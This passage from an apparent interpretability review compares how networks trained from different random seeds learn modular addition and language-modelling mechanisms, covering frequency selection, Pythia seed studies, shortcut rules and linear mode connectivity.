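Part of this agreement is a finding and part follows from the definition. Networks with different architectures could have used something other than waves, or many more frequencies than they did, so these results are evidence about training. But any neuron that computes a wave responds to an approximate coset, because every wave is positive on a run of neighbouring points when we list the numbers in a suitable order. The team acknowledge in their proof that all such waves satisfy their theorem. They began with the exact Chinese remainder theorem and broadened it after finding networks that used only one frequency with exact cosets.

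The description is also too general to predict some of the networks' behaviour. For example, the Pizza is weakest when its inputs are nearly opposite, which follows only from how that network combines them. Clock and Pizza therefore share McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm but differ in the details of the computation.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes a similar proposal in geometric terms. One point on each of two circles defines a point on a torus, the surface of a ring, and addition maps the torus to a single circle. The paper's hypothesis is that different architectures break this map into different intermediate steps. But any network that places its inputs on circles and computes the position of their sum carries out the same overall map, so researchers need to compare the intermediate steps to tell the mechanisms apart.

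McCracken's team conjectures that its proposal extends to all groups, citing the coset circuits for permutations. The team tested only modular addition, so the resemblance between the two tasks is suggestive but doesn't settle the dispute over S₅.

### How each neuron settles on a frequency

These comparisons describe networks after training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how networks trained from different seeds can learn the same algorithm but differ in detail. It tracks the frequencies inside each neuron of a one-hidden-layer network during training.

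At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all frequencies. For any one frequency *w*, the neuron's input weight for each number *j* has a part *α* cos(*wj* + *φ*), and its output weight for each candidate answer *j* has a part *β* cos(*wj* + *ψ*). The sizes of these waves are *α* and *β*, and the phases *φ* and *ψ* determine where they peak.

The two waves work together when *ψ* = 2*φ*. The neuron adds its readings of *x* and *y*:

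cos(*wx* + *φ*) + cos(*wy* + *φ*) = 2 cos(*w*(*x*−*y*)/2) cos(*w*(*x*+*y*)/2 + *φ*)

The analysis assumes that the neuron then squares this sum. Squaring doubles the angle, which produces a wave in *x* + *y* with phase 2*φ*. The output wave's phase, *ψ*, must match 2*φ* for the neuron to consistently raise the score of the right answer. The misalignment, *D* = 2*φ* − *ψ*, is the difference between the two phases.

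While the weights are small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, so neurons hardly affect each other's updates. Frequencies within a neuron also develop separately. Each one approximately follows

d*α*/d*t* = 2*p* *αβ* cos *D*

d*β*/d*t* = *p* *α*² cos *D*

d*D*/d*t* = −*p* (4*β* + *α*²/*β*) sin *D*

where *p* is the modulus and *t* is training time. (The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the separate phases give a plus.)

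The first two equations show that a well-aligned frequency grows fastest, since cos *D* is largest when *D* is zero. It also grows faster as it gets larger. The third shows that misalignment shrinks over time, more quickly for larger waves. A small initial advantage therefore becomes a large one. If three frequencies start at the same size, the equations give these sizes for the output wave, as multiples of the starting size:

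| Initial misalignment | When the aligned frequency has grown 10 times | When it has grown 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 100 |
| 60° | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 120° | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The frequency at 120° shrinks at first, because cos *D* is negative, and grows only once its misalignment falls below 90°. One frequency comes to dominate because it grows much faster than the others, not because the frequencies suppress one another.

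The team prove that, with high probability, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate each neuron. The proof assumes that all frequencies start at the same small size, the neurons square their inputs, and training uses every pair of numbers. When the starting sizes differ, frequencies that start larger also have an advantage. Chughtai's team had suggested that researchers might be able to predict a network's features from its initial weights, and under these assumptions they can do so for each neuron.

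The pattern also appeared outside the assumptions when the team trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, with the expected relation between its phases. The ReLU analysis predicts some leakage into multiples of that frequency, which weakens with the square of the multiple.

A single neuron's signal is noisy because its output depends on both the right answer and the neuron's own phase. If many neurons share a frequency but have evenly spread phases, the unwanted terms cancel. Random initial weights provide this spread of phases. In a test with 128 constructed neurons, the loss was almost zero when they covered all frequencies and phases. It was 1.64 when they shared a single frequency, and 4.82 when they covered every frequency but only a fifth of the phase range.

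Even an ideal network of this kind raises the scores of some wrong answers. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer, 11, scores highest, but 6 and 16 (twice each input) get peaks half as high. These smaller peaks come from the same dependence on the distance between inputs that weakens the Pizza algorithm. As the weights grow, the right answer's lead grows, and the softmax gives the wrong answers negligible probability.

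This is the most direct explanation of why separate runs differ in their components but learn the same algorithm. The seed determines which frequency each neuron takes, but the neuron ends up with the same form at any frequency and can contribute to the same computation. In this wide network, runs with different seeds also learn the same features, because all 11 frequencies appear somewhere in each run.

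The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used only five of 56 frequencies. If its 512 neurons had each settled on a frequency independently, they should have covered many more, so independent selection doesn't fully explain the result. Something must have coordinated the neurons. The shared embedding may plausibly have done so, since McCracken's team found that adding one reduces the number of frequencies. An explanation of why different seeds lead to different small sets of frequencies would have to include this coordination.

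### Different routes to the same solution

In the same analysis, neurons with one dominant frequency emerged both with and without grokking. There was no grokking when the team trained on every pair. When they held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, the network grokked, after first memorising its training set with the distorted Fourier solution described earlier.

During the memorising stage, the network first learned pairs that appeared in the training set both ways round, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. It memorised the others later. By then it was right on about 70% of the test pairs, because the architecture treats both orders alike and the network had seen those pairs reversed in training. It failed on the test pairs whose reversed versions it had not seen, so the 70% accuracy did not show partial generalisation.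 Two runs with the same test accuracy could therefore differ in how much of the general algorithm they had learned.

*Grokking vs. Learning: Same Features, Different Encodings* (2025) directly compares the two kinds of training. According to its subtitle, the networks learn the same features but store them differently.

*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) uses a hidden Markov model to compare many runs without reverse-engineering each one. The model represents training as moves between a few unobserved states, which it infers from measurements taken during training. Researchers can then describe each run by the states it passes through. The fitted models helped predict how long a run would take to converge.

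Some runs passed through what the researchers call *detour states*, which were related to how quickly networks converged and how much training depended on the random seed. The researchers could remove these detours by choosing more efficient training settings or a different architecture, so networks can learn the task without them.

These states are statistical summaries, so two runs in the same state may contain different circuits. A run that takes a detour may still end with the same mechanism as one that avoids it. To find out whether the mechanisms differ, researchers would have to apply tests such as those for Clock and Pizza to checkpoints from both kinds of run.

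## Language models compared across random seeds

Researchers can train a modular-addition network fifty times and work out the algorithm in each copy. Language models take far more compute to train, and nobody can fully describe what a trained one computes. Comparisons between seeds therefore rely on partial measures, such as what the models predict, what a probe can read from their activations and where their attention heads attend.

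### Fifty runs of Pythia

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models to add to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changes the initial weights. It also changes the text sequences, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them together. A difference between two runs could therefore come from the initial weights or the text.

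Accuracy on question-answering tasks began to improve around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, began to improve at about the same point and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. These curves were similar across seeds, and their average correlation between model sizes was 0.94 or higher on each of three measures.

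The team concluded that the models' representations remain similar across seeds. But they fitted separate probes to each run, so the results show only that the same information became readable at about the same time. Two models could still store or use that information differently.

The models agreed less on individual answers. The team compared each run with seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. The team suspect the early peak occurred because all the models started with the same wrong default answers.

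Only two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, both of them training models with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked and their scores dropped suddenly. The team divided each run into states based on weight statistics, using the method from *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*. Normal runs passed through the states in a fixed order, while the two outliers entered one of the states early, skipped the usual next transition and later fell back to an earlier state.

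The outliers left the usual path long before their scores fell, but this was not a useful early warning. The team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably from the states. The states also can't show whether the outliers learned a different mechanism.

### Better models can become less alike

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token. They used five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between pairs of models:

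KL = Σ *p*(token) × log [*p*(token) / *q*(token)]

Here *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the models make identical predictions.

For the first 16 steps, the models gave all tokens nearly equal probability and the divergence between them hardly changed. Between steps 16 and 256 they became much more alike, as they all learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, when they were starting to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

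The loss kept falling while the models diverged. To see how this can happen, suppose two models start by giving each of four tokens a probability of 0.25. Later, both give the correct token 0.4, but each also gives 0.4 to a different wrong token and 0.1 to each of the other two. The loss falls from 1.39 to 0.92 for both models, while the divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.42.

The models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, the fully trained models differed more from each other than untrained ones did. An average over all tokens can therefore hide lasting differences in what the models learned about less common words.

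The models began to reconverge at about the time in-context learning improved, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help stabilise training. However, Pythia's learning rate also peaks at around step 2,000 and then declines, and the smaller updates might let the models settle whether or not they have induction heads. Van der Wal and colleagues found that how fast representations changed roughly followed the learning rate, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the early rise in the learning rate may affect their results. Changing the length of that rise would show whether the start of reconvergence moves with it or with the induction heads.

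### The same timing in different layers

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes for attention heads that attend to the previous token. He calculated the average share of attention that each head gave to that token, then tracked the highest score in each model.

This score began to rise around step 1,000 in every seed. The average correlation between score curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. But any two curves that stay flat until about step 1,000 and then rise will correlate strongly. Trott also used only 16 checkpoints per run, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 900 would appear to have formed together.

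In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Two models of different sizes also had more similar curves when both were large. However, seeds of the same size were not more alike in larger models, and the nine smallest models were the most alike.

The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A head's layer matters, unlike its number within the layer, because only later layers can use its output. In this six-layer model, a previous-token head in layer 4 can pass information only to induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

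Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern in a study of words with more than one meaning. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's activations for the same word in two sentences matched people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. They also looked for heads that attended from the ambiguous noun to the adjective.

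In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, the match with human ratings changed sharply at similar checkpoints. The largest changes in attention to the adjective came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most strongly to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

This may not be independent confirmation, because the adjective always came immediately before the noun. In the original Pythia run, the pair tested two leading heads with phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb". One still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of", so it was mainly a previous-token head. The strongest heads in the other seeds could be the same previous-token heads that Trott already found in these models.

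The pair ablated heads only in the original runs. Ablating the two leading heads in the smallest model made its activations match human ratings less well, but even the intact model explained only 15% of the variation in those ratings. In the 410-million-parameter model, which explained 52%, ablating six selected heads had a very small effect on average, and the pair detected no effect in the best layer. The heads' causal role in the other seeds is untested, as it is in Trott's study.

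Van der Wal and colleagues varied both the initial weights and the sequence of tokens between seeds, so either could have caused the difference in layers. Rivière and Trott mistakenly describe the seeds as having read the same sequence, which would leave the initial weights as the only cause. As in the earlier comparison of susceptibilities, the models developed similarly overall but differed in which heads performed each function.

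### When runs fall into separate groups

A small sample of seeds can easily miss an uncommon outcome. If one run in ten learned a different mechanism, a sample of ten seeds would miss it about 35% of the time, and a sample of three about 73% of the time.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes addition models trained from hundreds of seeds on numbers of up to 35 digits. At many model sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add 40-digit numbers and one that largely could not.

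This grouping can make improvement with model size look more abrupt than it is. Suppose successful runs score 90% and all others score 0%. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% in a larger model, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Someone who trained one model of each size could easily see the same jump. The most common score also jumped in the addition experiments, while the average changed more smoothly.

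Even across all the seeds, successful runs first appeared abruptly, when the models had at least three layers or two heads per layer. Most runs still failed at those sizes, so the minimum size for learning an ability can be much smaller than the size at which a typical run learns it.

The researchers found similar groups of runs in Qwen2.5 language models. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into one group near 0% accuracy and another at 25% or higher. With more than 20% MMLU data, every run scored around 25% or higher. The groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

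Guessing would score 25%, so the runs differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The runs also shared almost all of their pretrained weights. The experiment therefore shows that chance can determine whether a model relearns a skill, but it is weaker evidence about how much fully independent pretraining runs would differ.

### Two rules with the same training loss

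Models with perfect accuracy can still rely on different information. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) demonstrated this with a task in which two rules always gave the same answer during training. For example, a document might give Anna's city as Paris three times and later as Rome once, among statements about other people. When the document ends by asking for Anna's city, a model can answer Rome because it is the most recent value or because it is the rarest.

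To separate the rules, the pair edited test documents so that the two values swapped frequencies:

| Document | Values for Anna's city, in order | Most recent | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Paris, Paris, Paris, Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Edited | Paris, Rome, Rome, Rome | Rome | Paris |

They then measured the *sign fraction*, the share of 400 test documents in which the edit raised the probability of Paris relative to Rome. A value near 1 means repetition consistently counts against an answer, and a value near 0 means it consistently counts in favour. A model that used only recency should hardly respond to the edit.

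The sign fraction measures the direction of a model's response but not its size. A model could rely mostly on recency and still have a sign fraction near 1 if repetition slightly lowered the odds of an answer in nearly every document. The sign fraction can therefore separate broad types of mechanism, but it can't prove that a model follows the rarity rule.

Liao and Liang trained transformers with 26 million parameters in 25 settings, using three seeds for each. The settings combined five repetition counts with five typical distances between the last update and the question. All 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy, but in 13 settings the sign fraction differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme case, the three values were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. The sampling error from using 400 documents was only about 0.025, so the lowest and highest runs, each taken alone, would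 have supported confident but opposite conclusions.

The timing of learning was more consistent. The models first learned a shortcut, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. If the distance had three equally likely values, this was right a third of the time. A sharp fall in the loss then marked the change to proper retrieval, and it came sooner when the old value appeared more often:

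| Copies of the old value | Step at which the loss fell fastest (seed averages) | Average sign fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,220–6,100 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1,740–2,660 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 740–1,180 | 0.86 |
| 12 | about 400 (two seeds) | 0.96 |
| 16 | about 400 (two seeds) | 0.88 |

The pair conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one, which is a little too strong. The average sign fraction also rose as the number of copies increased from 3 to 12, so the data seem to have made one kind of response more likely without guaranteeing it in a given run.

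Some of the differences may also reflect unfinished training. In one run, the sign fraction was 0.34 at step 10,000 and 0.86 at step 12,000, and accuracy was perfect at both steps. Training for twice as long changed the final value by up to 0.55 in some settings. The seeds may therefore have been moving towards the same mechanism at different speeds.

### Forking a run to find when its outcome settles

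Seeds that start from different weights can't show when their outcomes became fixed. Frankle and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They copied a network at some point in training and trained the two copies to the end with the data in different orders. They then measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights:

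*W*(*α*) = (1 − *α*)*W*₁ + *αW*₂

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the weights change steadily from those of one copy to those of the other. A rise in error along the way is a barrier. If the error stays low, the networks are *linearly connected*, and the checkpoint they were forked from was already stable to changes in data order. Forking the run at successively later checkpoints shows when this stability begins.

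According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard image-recognition networks become stable early in training, and later changes in data order leave them in the same linearly connected region. Connected networks also shared the same "winning ticket", a small subset of connections that can be trained alone to match the full network. Both copies therefore have some structure in common, but they began with the same initial weights, so the test does not show what would happen with different ones.

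Lubana and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that two networks use different mechanisms if there is a barrier between them, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their weights. This can hold only after researchers account for different weights that compute the same thing. For example, a network that multiplies two weights, *a* and *b*, with a loss of (1 − *ab*)²/2, gives the same output when both weights are 1 as when both are −1. Halfway between these solutions both weights are 0, so the loss rises to 0.5 even though both solutions do the same calculation. Swapping neurons can create the same problem in larger networks, which makes barriers between independently trained language models hard to interpret.

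The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same either. For example, a single weight could control how much a network relies on recency and how much on rarity. Both rules give the same answer on Liao and Liang's training documents, so the loss would stay the same as that weight moved from pure recency to pure rarity, even though the networks at the two ends use different rules. Researchers would also have to measure the loss on edited documents to see the difference.

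Forking could still help explain the layer differences in Pythia. Researchers could fork a small model before step 1,000 and train the copies on different text. If the previous-token head formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others, that would show that data order can determine the layer. If it formed in the same layer in every copy, the layer was probably determined before the fork.

### Why separate runs agree

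The agreement between Pythia seeds could come from their shared data. Experiments support this explanation for the agreement in timing. Liao and Liang changed when retrieval appeared by changing how often values repeated, and Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed only when text repeated often and reliably enough. But none of the Pythia comparisons included the same models trained on different text, so they can't measure how much the shared data contributed.

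The models also share an architecture and a learning-rate schedule. In small networks, architecture can determine the algorithm, as when the type of attention led networks to add with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Liao and Liang tried models with 4 and 12 layers instead of 8. Retrieval still appeared sooner with more repetition, but the sign fraction varied about as much with depth as with the seed. Architecture therefore does not always narrow the choice to one mechanism. The seed comparisons did not vary the learning-rate schedule, so it could explain some of the shared timing in Pythia.

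A bias towards simple patterns explains the early agreement well. The Pythia seeds became more alike while learning token frequencies and diverged when they began to use context. The bias explains less about later training, when many complex patterns could reduce the loss. Chughtai and colleagues found that even small networks did not consistently learn the representation that performed best for its weight norm.

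Runs might also agree because few solutions work. Every Pythia seed developed a head that attends to the previous token, which is unsurprising because this operation is simple and useful. This explanation is hard to test because researchers can't list all the mechanisms that a language model could have learned. Larger models agree more closely, but that doesn't show whether the explanation is right, because models that predict the same text better tend to give similar probabilities even if they compute them differently.

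Liao and Liang's task allows a more specific test, because at least two rules fit the training data perfectly. In 12 of the 25 settings, the seeds stayed within 0.3 of one another even though the data did not distinguish the rules. Something other than the training loss may have favoured one kind of response in those settings, although three seeds are too few to rule out chance. Liao and Liang did not run a comparison in which the two rules gave different answers during training. If the variation between seeds shrank sharply in such an experiment, it would be strong evidence that runs agree on a mechanism when only one fits the data.
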